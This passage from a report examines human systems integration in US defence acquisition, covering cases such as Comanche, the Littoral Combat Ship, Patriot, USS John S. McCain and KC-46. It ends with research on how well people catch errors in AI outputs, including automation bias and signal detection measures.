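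The main weakness is the word count. "The programme manager will manage performance risk" contains three HSI words out of seven but does not concern anyone who will use the system, while "The screen is unreadable in sunlight" does concern users and contains none. In a weapons document, "performance" may well refer to the speed of an aircraft, and "management" may be part of an office's name. A high count may therefore reflect the type of document more than the attention anyone paid to users. Even a document that is about training is not evidence that anyone followed it.

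The number of documents also overstates the sample size, because documents from the same programme share its managers, technology and problems. With only 16 programmes, a few unusual ones could produce the pattern. Algarín recorded when each document appeared relative to Milestone B, when the Department awards development contracts, but she reports no result for timing. The study therefore does not show whether attention to people works better when it comes early.

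### What a stronger study would need

None of this research compares similar programmes with and without HSI. A randomised trial would be impractical because major weapons are few, expensive and very different from each other. But without some comparison, nobody can say how many of Comanche's 500 improvements would have happened anyway.

The benefits were hard to measure from the start. In a report on research begun in 1985 on the light helicopter programme that became Comanche, the U.S. Army Research Institute said it was a major challenge to find methods for realistically estimating MANPRINT's effect on performance and cost. In 2007 the National Research Council committee still found that methods for estimating how much HSI work a project needed were largely ad hoc. Its members knew from experience that programme managers often thought the cost and delay of such work outweighed the benefit.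 Weak evidence makes it hard to persuade those managers otherwise.

Later researchers did not fill the gap. In *The F119 Engine*, Liu, Valerdi and colleagues (2010) studied the engine that Pratt & Whitney had developed for the F-22 fighter. They hoped to compare the cost of HSI with that of systems engineering as a whole. The data either had not been kept or could not be found, so they relied mainly on interviews with the company's engineers and could not calculate a return on investment.

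Independent estimates are also scarce. GAO, which had no stake in MANPRINT's success, thought the Army's maintenance goal for Comanche was probably too optimistic. That does not make the other estimates wrong, but a buyer should not use a ratio such as 44 to 1 in its own business case.

There is also little evidence from systems in service. Some of the National Research Council committee's more useful examples come from telephone companies, where staff handle many similar calls and managers can time each one. Before NYNEX adopted a new workstation for its operators, its researchers modelled the work keystroke by keystroke and found that the new design would make operators less productive. The company credited this analysis and the decisions that followed with saving $2 million a year. At US West, a new speech recognition system for directory enquiries made calls significantly longer. Specialists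 analysed more than 500 calls and helped redesign the dialogue, and the company then made the labour savings it had expected. These cases are closer to an AI purchase than a helicopter is, but the committee chose them as successes, so they do not show how often such work fails.

*An Annotated Bibliography of MANPRINT-Related Assessments and Evaluations* lists reports that the Army could already use for a better study. Researchers could choose systems that later entered service, list the problems that assessors had found before production and find out which ones the Army fixed. They could then compare maintenance hours, accidents and staffing for the fixed and unfixed problems. They would need to account for the possibility that managers may have fixed the easiest problems first. Someone other than the MANPRINT office should do the study.

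### Whether the requirements made the difference

A written requirement is neither necessary for good design work nor enough to guarantee it. The clearest case where one seems to have helped is the T800, the engine for Comanche. Warwick, in *Battle To Reengine UH-60 Black Hawk, AH-64 Apache Begins*, dates the engine competition to 1985, the year before the Army made MANPRINT a selection criterion for all new systems. In its request for bids, the Army required that the design not increase the number of maintainers or the skill they needed.

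The winner was a partnership between two manufacturers, Allison and Garrett. Its engineers built the engine in modules and eliminated scheduled overhauls. They gave each electrical connector a different arrangement of pins so a mechanic could not plug it into the wrong place. According to the U.S. Army's *The MANPRINT Program*, users needed only six common hand tools to maintain the engine, depot tool inventories fell by 76 percent, and work on the flight line required fewer people.

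These are changes to a real design, so they are stronger evidence than a 20-year forecast. The figures still need care, because Booher gives a reduction of up to 40 percent in the training burden in one place and a 40 percent reduction in maintenance hours in another. Although Comanche ended, its engine powers the AW159 Wildcat helicopter, according to Wikipedia's *LHTEC T800*, so someone could check the claims against maintenance records.

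Booher gives scoring weights only for the competition to build the helicopter itself. MANPRINT and training counted for 17.5 percent of the score, the same as reliability and logistics and half as much as technical merit. In earlier competitions, the Army had scattered these subjects under other headings. It told bidders about the change when it requested proposals, so they knew they could lose the contract over a poor plan for crews and mechanics.

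Competition sometimes discouraged improvements that the Army had not asked for. Boeing-Sikorsky's first rotor blade met the government's specifications, but the company's own MANPRINT and logistics staff thought it would be hard to maintain and transport. The design team was still competing for the contract and was reluctant to spend money on anything the Army did not require. The staff persisted, and the company redesigned the blade with 395 hours of extra work. Analysts later forecast that the redesign would save the Army about $150 million. The requirements alone did not produce the better blade; the company also needed staff who understood maintenance and had enough influence to change the design.

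The F119 engine allows a rough comparison between two suppliers facing the same demand. Pratt & Whitney and General Electric were competing for the F-22 engine contract, and the Air Force had told both that it wanted more reliable engines that were easier to maintain. Liu and colleagues report that General Electric made significant improvements, but Pratt & Whitney made maintenance the centre of its strategy. Its engineers visited Air Force bases, where mechanics showed them jobs meant for one person that took two or more to do safely. The chief engineer, Frank Gillette, then required the whole design team to make the engine serviceable with five hand tools. Mechanics also had to be able to remove each replaceable unit within 20 minutes, using one tool and without removing any other unit first.

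When the Air Force awarded the F-22 contract in 1991, its Secretary named the engines' reliability and maintainability as an important consideration. The Air Force's demand probably made a difference, since both suppliers improved their engines. But both faced the same demand, so it cannot explain why Pratt & Whitney went further. The company did so because of its leadership and its engineers' contact with mechanics.

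The evidence therefore supports using early requirements to make suppliers take users seriously. It does not show that a requirement is enough on its own, or how much difference any requirement makes. Someone also chose to publish all these cases as successes. An engine built under the same limit that was still hard to maintain would be less likely to appear in a MANPRINT bulletin.

An early requirement can also be wrong. The National Research Council committee recommended that contracts include HSI requirements that the buyer can verify, but it thought that fixing them before anyone understood them was as risky as leaving them undefined. It suggested stating early what people must be able to do with the system and adding detail at each later stage of development. A buyer with only one contract has no later stages, so it needs to learn most of what it can from trials before writing the final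 requirements.

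## Programmes where the rules failed

In 2003 the US Navy made crew size a binding requirement for a new type of warship, the Littoral Combat Ship, before anyone had built one. HSI specialists ask for such early requirements, but the Navy set a maximum to save money, and the crews were overworked. Some other programmes had sound rules that officials did not follow, and one had a good requirement that the supplier did not meet.

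### A ceiling on the crew: the Littoral Combat Ship

The Navy wanted the ship for shallow coastal waters. It would carry interchangeable sets of equipment, called mission modules, for fighting small boats, clearing mines or hunting submarines. According to GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014), the Navy planned a core crew of 40 to run the ship and another 15 to 20 people to operate the module. A frigate has about 170 sailors and a destroyer about 250. Contractors would do most routine maintenance in port, and staff on shore would handle administration. The Navy expected this to reduce operating and support costs, which usually make up about 70 percent of a ship's lifetime cost.

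The 2003 requirement capped the core crew at 50. This was a key performance parameter, so a ship that missed it could trigger a re-evaluation of the whole programme. Adding bunks for more than 50 would have required significant design changes.

In 2012 four internal Navy studies warned of problems including tired crews and poor training. When the first ship, USS Freedom, sailed for Singapore in 2013, the Navy added 10 sailors, bringing the core crew to its maximum. The Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research organisation that works for the Navy, found that the crew averaged about six hours of sleep a day, against a Navy standard of eight, and that engineers slept even less. This was no better than earlier studies had found with crews of 40.

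Crew size was only one cause of the sailors' lack of sleep. Sailors told GAO that they lost the most sleep when major equipment broke down, particularly the diesel generators. Navy officials also said that sailors do not expect eight hours of sleep at sea and may prefer to spend some of that time on other things.

Even a crew of 50 needed unplanned help. Some of the mission module crew stood watches and maintained the engines. They could do this because the module for fighting small boats comes with engineers, but the one for hunting submarines does not. Two to six contractors were also on board, and sailors in the engineering department said the ship would not have got under way without them.

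Much of the expected saving disappeared. The number of shore staff supporting the ships rose from 271 to 862 in about three years. GAO calculated that each ship might cost at least as much per year over its lifetime as a frigate or destroyer. The Defense Department objected that incomplete records made older ships look cheaper than they were. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2022) reports that the Navy's estimate for operating and supporting 35 ships rose from $38 billion in 2011 to more than $60 billion in 2018, after adjusting for inflation.

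The Navy changed how it crewed the ships after a 2016 review. GAO's public report leaves out the new personnel requirements because the Defense Department considers them sensitive. In 2022 the Navy proposed adding about 25 sailors to each crew assigned to surface warfare, according to Seapower, a naval magazine.

The Navy's basic mistake was to set a maximum crew size before measuring the work. In 2014, 11 years after the Navy set that maximum, its analysts were still working out how many people USS Freedom needed. By then the Navy had received four ships and committed to buying 24. In a 2003 review of four other ship programmes, GAO had recommended that the Navy require programmes to use human systems integration (HSI) to set their crew size goals.

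### Changing the formula: cruisers and destroyers

The Navy also reduced the crews of its existing ships. To decide how many enlisted sailors a ship needs, Navy analysts list the work to be done at sea, and a computer model converts the list into a number of required posts. The Navy then decides how many of those posts it can fund and assigns people to them.

GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010) describes two sets of changes. The first, called optimal manning, began in October 2001 with trials on one cruiser and one destroyer. The Navy removed some lookouts and combined several watch positions into one. It studied the tasks involved before extending the changes to other ships in 2004.

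The second set of changes had no such support. In February 2002 the Navy altered three numbers in the model:

- the standard working week at sea rose from 67 hours to 70;
- the allowance for fetching and putting away tools and manuals fell from 30 percent to 15 percent;
- the allowance for tiredness, interruptions and similar delays fell from 20 percent to between 2 and 8 percent.

Each change lowered the model's estimate of how many sailors a ship needed, although the work stayed the same. For example, a ship with 14,000 hours of work a week needs 209 sailors if each works 67 hours, but only 200 if each works 70.

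Officials told GAO that they had changed the numbers to lower the requirement to the number of posts the Navy already funded. They reasoned that ships had long managed with fewer people than the model called for. They also cited a 2001 CNA study, but it covered only one ship, and its authors had warned against using it to lengthen the working week on others.

GAO gives the average number of enlisted sailors per ship before and after the changes:

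| | Required, 2001 | Required, 2009 | On board, 2001 | On board, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruiser | 383 | 301 | 342 | 291 |
| Destroyer | 324 | 259 | 290 | 240 |

In 2001 the average cruiser was 41 sailors short of its requirement. By 2009 it was only 10 short, even though it had 51 fewer people on board. Anyone looking only at the shortfall would have thought crewing had improved.

The effect on the ships was harder to establish. Crews told GAO that their ships were in worse condition, but GAO found no clear trend in accidents or inspection results up to 2009, though the numbers were small and people from other ships had helped crews prepare for inspections. In 2010 the Navy decided that the cuts had harmed readiness and began to restore some posts. GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) found that higher maintenance costs had offset the savings on personnel. Navy officials blamed both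 smaller crews and longer deployments, and GAO did not separate the two.

There is better evidence of overwork. *SecNav Questions Reports of 100-Hour Work Weeks for Sailors* (2017) reports that a 2014 Navy study, also discussed in GAO's *The Size and Composition of Navy Ship Crews* (2017), found that sailors were on duty for 108 hours a week, against an allowance of 81. That included 90 hours of productive work, 20 more than the standard. The Navy Secretary, Richard Spencer, dismissed the figures because sailors had reported their own hours and, he believed, had counted meals as work. But a fuller study, completed in 2018, led the Navy to change its formula, and it then calculated that a destroyer needed 32 more people.

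More realistic requirements did not solve the problem, because the Navy did not fill all the required posts. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) reports that the average shortfall against required posts grew from 8 percent in 2016 to 15 percent in 2020. Until about 2021, the Navy compared crews with funded posts rather than required ones, which made the shortfall look smaller. GAO also surveyed officers in 2020 and estimated that 67 percent had slept five hours or less a day on their latest deployment. In 2023 the Navy reported an average of about five and a quarter hours of sleep for its surface fleet, according to Military Times (2023).

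### Patriot: operators who trusted the computer

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Operators may have only seconds to respond to a ballistic missile, so the computer classifies what the radar detects. In automatic mode, it also fires unless someone stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

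The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The inquiry by Britain's Ministry of Defence, published as *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The computer's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry considered them much too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. Some of the Patriot battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew had less information from other units.

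The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. They were fully trained, but the training had taught them to recognise general types of threat, not false alarms. A person approved the shot, so the formal requirement for a human decision was met but did not prevent the mistake.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre writes that the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

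The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that Patriot had successfully engaged eight of the nine ballistic missiles it fired at, and probably the ninth. By that measure, Patriot had done what the Army bought it to do. But the Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many earlier exercises, and the Board could not understand why nobody had fixed it. The Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

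John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since its early years and studied its operators after the shootings. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that automation changed the operators' job without making it easier. They had to supervise a computer and recognise when it was wrong, which takes more expertise than following a drill, but the Army still trained them mainly in drills. According to Hawley, earlier tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but the Army had not adequately addressed the problem in either the software or the training.

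### USS John S. McCain: controls that hid who was steering

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The ship's new touch-screen bridge system let the crew control steering and speed from several stations.

The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the events in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019). The captain saw that the sailor at the helm was struggling to manage both steering and speed, so he ordered a second sailor, at the next station, to take over the speed. The crew accidentally transferred the steering as well. The first sailor found that the wheel had no effect and reported that the ship had lost steering, although it could still be steered from the second station.

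The crew then tried to slow the ship. The touch-screen throttles for its two propeller shafts were not linked, so at first only one shaft slowed, which turned the ship towards the tanker. The two vessels collided about three minutes after the report of lost steering.

Two features of the design contributed. The backup steering mode in use let one station take control without the other's agreement, and the touch screen showed less clearly than a pair of physical levers that the throttles were moving separately. But the NTSB mainly blamed the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. Some of the sailors on watch had come temporarily from a cruiser with different steering controls and had not been trained enough on this ship's system.

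The Navy also found that overwork and tiredness contributed to this collision and to another fatal one that summer. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024) attributes both partly to crew shortages.

The NTSB recommended that the Navy apply an established human factors standard when it modernises bridge controls. In 2019 the Navy asked crews what they wanted, which it could have done before it bought the system, and announced that it would replace the touch-screen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones.

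### KC-46: who pays when the operator cannot see

The KC-46 is a US Air Force tanker that refuels other aircraft in flight. An operator steers a rigid pipe, called the boom, into the receiving aircraft. On older tankers the operator looks through a window. Boeing designed the KC-46 without one, so the operator sits near the cockpit and uses cameras and a three-dimensional display, known together as the remote vision system.

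According to GAO's *KC-46 Tanker* (2022), the tanker's vision system did not meet the contract's requirement for a sufficiently clear picture in all lighting conditions. In tests in 2017 and 2018, glare at certain sun angles made the image wash out or go black for a moment. At night, operators could not distinguish the tip of the boom from the other aircraft. They also had trouble judging depth, and the boom sometimes struck an aircraft without their noticing, damaging its coating.

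Because the system had failed a requirement, Boeing had to pay to correct it. The Air Force had also been withholding 20 percent of its aircraft payments until Boeing fixed the faults. But in April 2020 it released $882 million of this money to help Boeing with supply problems during the pandemic.

In August 2016 the Air Force accepted Boeing's proposed figure for the stiffness of the boom without fully testing it. Tests in 2018 showed that the boom was too stiff for lighter aircraft such as the A-10 and F-16. Their pilots had to use extra thrust to hold position, which could make the aircraft lunge forward and hit the boom. The Air Force had to pay for the boom's redesign because it had agreed to the figure.

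Both faults affected the same refuelling operation, but who paid depended on how the requirements were worded. One requirement stated what the operator needed, "sufficient visual clarity in all lighting conditions", while the other specified a stiffness figure for the equipment, which turned out to be wrong.

The repair was slow even with the better requirement. In April 2020 Boeing and the Air Force agreed on a redesigned vision system, RVS 2.0. Defense One (2025) reports that the planned delivery date slipped from March 2024 to October 2025, then to 2026 and mid-2027. According to Breaking Defense (2025), officials attributed one of the earlier delays to certification by the Federal Aviation Administration.

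The government's financial protection also weakened. GAO warned in 2022 that the Air Force planned to approve the new design, and accept financial responsibility for it, before testing a prototype in realistic conditions. GAO recommended testing the prototype before approval or soon afterwards, but the Air Force disagreed. If the design has further faults, the government may have to pay to correct them.

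In June 2026 Boeing (2026) announced that it had completed the first phase of flight tests. The Air Force is trying to install the new system faster than planned, according to Air University. In February 2026 the KC-46 still had two critical deficiencies in its vision system and one in its boom, according to a summary of a GAO review by Legis1, a news service.

Official readiness figures can understate the effect on refuelling. GAO's *Aerial Refueling Tankers* (2026) notes that the Air Force may count a tanker as "mission capable" if it can carry cargo or patients, even if it cannot refuel other aircraft. The Air Force may have its best chance to press Boeing for fixes before the next purchase. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force wants to resolve the deficiencies before signing a contract for 75 more aircraft in 2028.

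### Five ways the rules failed

Five mechanisms recur in these cases, although none of them explains every case:

| | Littoral Combat Ship | Reduced crews | Patriot | McCain | KC-46 vision | KC-46 boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer accepted a plan in place of performance | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Buyer traded human needs for cost or schedule | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Unclear |
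| Reviewers could not stop the programme | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Users tested the system too late | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Training came last | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |

**Plans in place of performance.** The Navy's workload analysis for the Littoral Combat Ship USS Freedom started from the official plan, in which the core crew and the module crew worked separately. It therefore did not account for the help that the core crew was receiving from the module crew and contractors. An analysis that starts from the plan is likely to confirm it. CNA similarly criticises how the Navy sets crew requirements in general, because the Navy's analysts take the technology as given and use decades-old assumptions about working hours. The KC-46 vision system is the exception, because the contract required a result and testers checked it.

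**Some programmes traded human needs for cost or schedule.** The Navy's crew cuts are the clearest example. On the McCain, cost or schedule pressure affected the crew more than the design of the controls. In *Navy Readiness*, Pendleton (2017) told the Senate that the Navy had set aside no dedicated training time for cruisers and destroyers based in Japan, including the McCain, because it wanted them available for operations. Such a trade can be reasonable if the buyer knows what it is giving up. The Air Force kept buying KC-46s with a faulty vision system because its old tankers were wearing out, and a tanker with limits on its use may be better than none. But in 2022 GAO expected the Air Force to buy at least 118 of the 175 production aircraft before it finished testing the repairs, and each of those would then need a refit.

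**Reviewers without a veto.** The Navy's own auditors reported in 2005 that it had changed its crew model without verifiable analysis. The Navy replied that it had asked for money to study the working week, but by April 2010 GAO could find no evidence that anyone had done the study. The Navy did not complete a full reassessment until 2018. GAO also recommended in 2010 that the Navy assess the risks of the Littoral Combat Ship's small crews, and it was still repeating the recommendation in 2014 while the Navy bought more ships. Most of these critics were auditors rather than HSI specialists. Like the MANPRINT assessors, they could report a problem but could not hold up the programme.

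**Users tested too late.** The Air Force approved the first production of the KC-46 in August 2016, and testers found the faults in the vision system and the boom over the next two years. The Navy ordered many more Littoral Combat Ships before it deployed the first one overseas. With Patriot, however, exercises and tests had revealed serious problems before the war, so earlier testing would not have helped unless someone had been obliged to act on the results.

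**Training was left until last.** The 10 sailors who joined USS Freedom had no training specific to the ship, because the Navy chose them only months before departure and the full course takes about two years. More experienced sailors had to teach them. People on board averaged about an hour of training a day, but the planned working day included no time for it.

The Navy had also been saving money on other training. In 2003 it replaced a six-month course for new officers with computer discs to study on board, saving about $50 million a year. It measured the saving and the time spent, but not how well the officers did their jobs. Leaders on 11 ships told GAO that people trained by the new methods needed more teaching on board, where smaller crews had less time to provide it. On the Japan-based cruisers and destroyers, the share of warfare certifications that had expired rose from 7 percent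 in January 2015 to 37 percent in June 2017.

Training could not have solved the KC-46's problem, however. An operator cannot learn to see an image that has gone black.

### Bad rules and ignored rules

It matters whether a rule was wrong or people failed to follow it, because the two problems need different solutions.

Some of the rules were wrong. The limit of 50 crew on the Littoral Combat Ship protected the budget, but no equally strong requirement protected the crew's sleep or workload. The Navy's method for calculating crew sizes left out work in port because the Navy assumed that ships were always busier at sea. Crews told GAO that work in port was growing, partly because of new antiterrorism duties. Even careful use of the method would therefore have produced the wrong crew size. The Navy changed the method in 2019, and studies of work in port then led to higher crew requirements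 for two classes of ship.

In other cases the rule was sound but officials ignored it. The Navy's instructions required proper analysis before anyone changed the assumptions in the crew model, and the Navy also had a sleep standard and a crew certification system. For the KC-46, the Defense Department's Inspector General found that programme officials had not checked that the boom worked fully, although their own test plans required it. Someone needed the authority and the motive to enforce the existing rules in these cases, and another rule of the same kind would not have helped.

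The KC-46 vision system belongs in neither group. The Air Force wrote a good requirement, tested the system against it and made the supplier responsible for the repair. Even if the fix arrives as planned, operators will have waited about ten years for it since the first fault was found. The requirement protected the Air Force's money, at least at first, but it could not make up for finding the problem after production had started.

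The Patriot and McCain cases are harder to classify. In both, a person formally had control, so a rule requiring a human operator would have made no difference. The Patriot crew had not learned to recognise a false alarm, and the McCain's crew did not know which station was steering. A useful test would have checked whether ordinary crews could notice a misclassified aircraft or an accidental transfer of steering, and correct it in time.

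### Faults that persist

Many of these weaknesses remain in current defence programmes. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the Defense Department's test policies with the practices of leading companies. Those companies involve testers from the beginning, test repeatedly as the design develops, ask users for feedback throughout and use detailed digital models of the product.

The Department's policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices. Its policies for major programmes and for its main faster alternative, which together account for most weapons spending, largely did not. GAO found the same gap in documents from eight current programmes. Teams can do more than policy requires, so these programmes may not have neglected their users, but the policies would not force a reluctant manager to consult users early.

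GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes an augmented-reality headset that the Army spent years developing for soldiers in close combat, at an estimated cost of $1.8 billion. The Army produced nearly 10,000 of the first two versions, which did not meet soldiers' needs. It will put them into storage and may use some for testing. More generally, GAO says that programmes pass their early milestone reviews on "paperwork and promises" instead of evidence of how the product performs. It partly blames the budget process, which rewards officials for committing money quickly.

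The Navy has not solved its crewing problem either. GAO reported in 2024 that the Navy's data on the size and skills of its crews were not reliable enough. By January 2026 the Navy had put one office in charge of crew fatigue, and it expected to have a plan to fund and introduce a solution by September 2027, ten years after the McCain collision.

The reforms of 2025 could make some of these faults worse. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the office that oversees operational testing to cut its civilian staff and drop any work the law does not require. The Secretary's overhaul of defence acquisition in November added orders to reduce oversight of testing and simplify test requirements. GAO had finished its draft on testing by then and did not assess the effects. Faster development could help if it lets users try early versions sooner, but if programmes simply do less testing, more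 of them will discover after production that people cannot use the systems.

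## How well people supervise AI systems

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had full training and the power to hold fire. Researchers now study people in a similar position, with lower stakes, by giving them AI outputs, some of which the researchers know to be wrong, and counting how many errors they correct. In most recent experiments people missed a large share of the errors, and in some they also rejected correct advice. The results vary too much for a buyer to apply a figure from one job to another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and accountability.

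### Why people miss errors

Aviation researchers first described automation bias, and others later found it among doctors using decision software. It leads to two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. A benefits clerk makes an error of commission by suspending a payment because the system wrongly recommends it, and an error of omission by overlooking a fraudulent claim because the system did not flag it. If an office shows its clerks only the flagged cases, they cannot catch fraud that the system missed.

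Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 percent to 46 percent, and inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80 percent to 20 percent.

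People also check less when a system is usually right, because they rarely find mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one regular user of AI said they had examined a system's work at first and stopped once they knew it was "doing a good job". This is a sensible way to treat a reliable tool, so the habit is hard to train away. Experiments may therefore overstate how well people supervise AI. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw wrong suggestions in 12 of the last 40 cases, while someone supervising a good system might see one in several hundred. On the other hand, people in an experiment have less reason to be careful than people whose mistakes have consequences.

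People who no longer do a task themselves may, over time, lose the skill to judge it. Another interviewee said their coding was getting rusty. The evidence for this loss of skill is much thinner than for automation bias. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, for instance, relies mainly on opinion articles and surveys for its warning that trainee doctors may stop reasoning for themselves. A buyer should plan for the loss without assuming that anyone knows how fast it happens.

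The opposite fault is to override correct outputs, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges often override algorithmic recommendations. In one trial, judges followed the recommendations 70 percent of the time. Some judges outperformed the algorithm, so a high override rate can reflect good or bad judgement.

### The two error rates

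A buyer needs two numbers to tell whether an overseer has good judgement or is just suspicious of the system. The hit rate is the share of the system's errors that the overseer catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer overturns. Both measures come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise.

Suppose a benefits system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and two clerks each review all of them:

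| | Clerk A | Clerk B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 20 | 16 | 19 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 95% |
| Correct recommendations overturned, out of 980 | 98 | 441 |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 45% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.1 | 1.8 |

Clerk B catches more errors because they overturn recommendations far more readily, but they are worse at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones. The last row measures this ability as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Someone who overturned recommendations at random would score zero. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion. It recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors, so that false alarms count too.

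Even Clerk A overturns about six correct recommendations for every error caught, because correct recommendations are so much more common. How readily an overseer should overturn recommendations depends on how rare errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is. If a missed error and a false alarm are equally serious, a clerk should overturn a recommendation only when the evidence is at least 49 times (980 ÷ 20) as likely to appear with a wrong recommendation as with a correct one. If a missed error is ten times as serious, the threshold falls to 4.9. The agency has to decide how serious each kind of mistake is, since individual overseers will probably judge this differently.

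Small tests give unreliable rates. An overseer who catches all four errors in a short test has a hit rate of 100 percent, but might well miss the next one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a standard correction that adds half a hit to the number of hits and one error to the number of errors, which gives 4.5 out of 5, or 90 percent. It also advises estimating sensitivity across several test items.

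### Hiring and lending professionals

The largest experiment on overseers' own biases comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task and decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done in these tasks.

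About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no measurable difference. Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Participants who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared under the fair AI and reversed in favour of men under the generic AI. The generic AI also led participants to discriminate against Italian applicants.

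Yet the participants did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the recommendation, but participants with AI earned no more than those without it. Their preferences for men or women, or for Italians or Germans, affected their choices as much with AI as without it.

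The final decisions therefore reflected some of the machine's bias and some of the overseer's. The experiment was artificial. Participants were paid about five euros and saw six facts about each applicant, and nobody learned whether a recommendation had been right. But the 13 participants interviewed afterwards put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override recommendations, which suggests a problem that would also exist in a real office.

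### Checking what language models write

Language models produce fluent text, so a wrong answer can look like a right one. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical information service, the physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited, and between 13 and 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors. Three-quarters of the participants considered the drafts safe. The group was small, but the participants were qualified and familiar with the task.

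Training in AI did not prevent the problem in a larger test of diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, which compared physicians who received erroneous advice from a language model with physicians who received error-free advice. The physicians could choose whether to use the model. In *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, Qazi (2026) reports that when the model gave a confident but wrong diagnosis, accuracy fell by 14 percentage points relative to unassisted physicians, which does not match the trial's stated comparison. If the comparison was instead with physicians who received error-free advice, some of the gap reflects the help those physicians got, and bad advice may have lowered accuracy by less than 14 points.

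In one trial in real clinics, however, physicians probably did not copy a chatbot's conclusions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had received the chatbot's material before a consultation with those of physicians who had not, and a statistical classifier could barely distinguish them. The test does not show whether the physicians would have caught a serious mistake in the material.

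Checking an AI system's output can also take longer than doing the work without it. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their physicians. The researchers concluded that editing an AI draft may take a physician more time than writing the reply from scratch. An agency that buys such a tool to save time will be under pressure to let its staff check less.

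### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task with little or no help, in many steps such as editing files and running commands. Some agents ask for permission before each risky step, so one person may face dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Most research so far concerns programmers, who adopted agents early.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that developers oversee agents in at least four ways: they set limits beforehand, plan the work with the agent, watch it as it runs and review the result. Because developers find the agent's code hard to review, some treat passing tests as a guarantee that it is correct.

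Dissanayake and colleagues measured how often people fix defects that automatic checks miss. They asked 36 people who knew the programming language Python to each complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the checks missed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 percent of these defects in the first round of tasks. After seeing their results, they fixed 51 percent in the second.

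Participants' confidence gave almost no warning of missed defects. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better indicator, as they spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Skilled programmers did better, but frequent users of AI agents did no better than people who rarely used them. For an agency choosing overseers, knowledge of the subject therefore seems to matter more than familiarity with AI tools.

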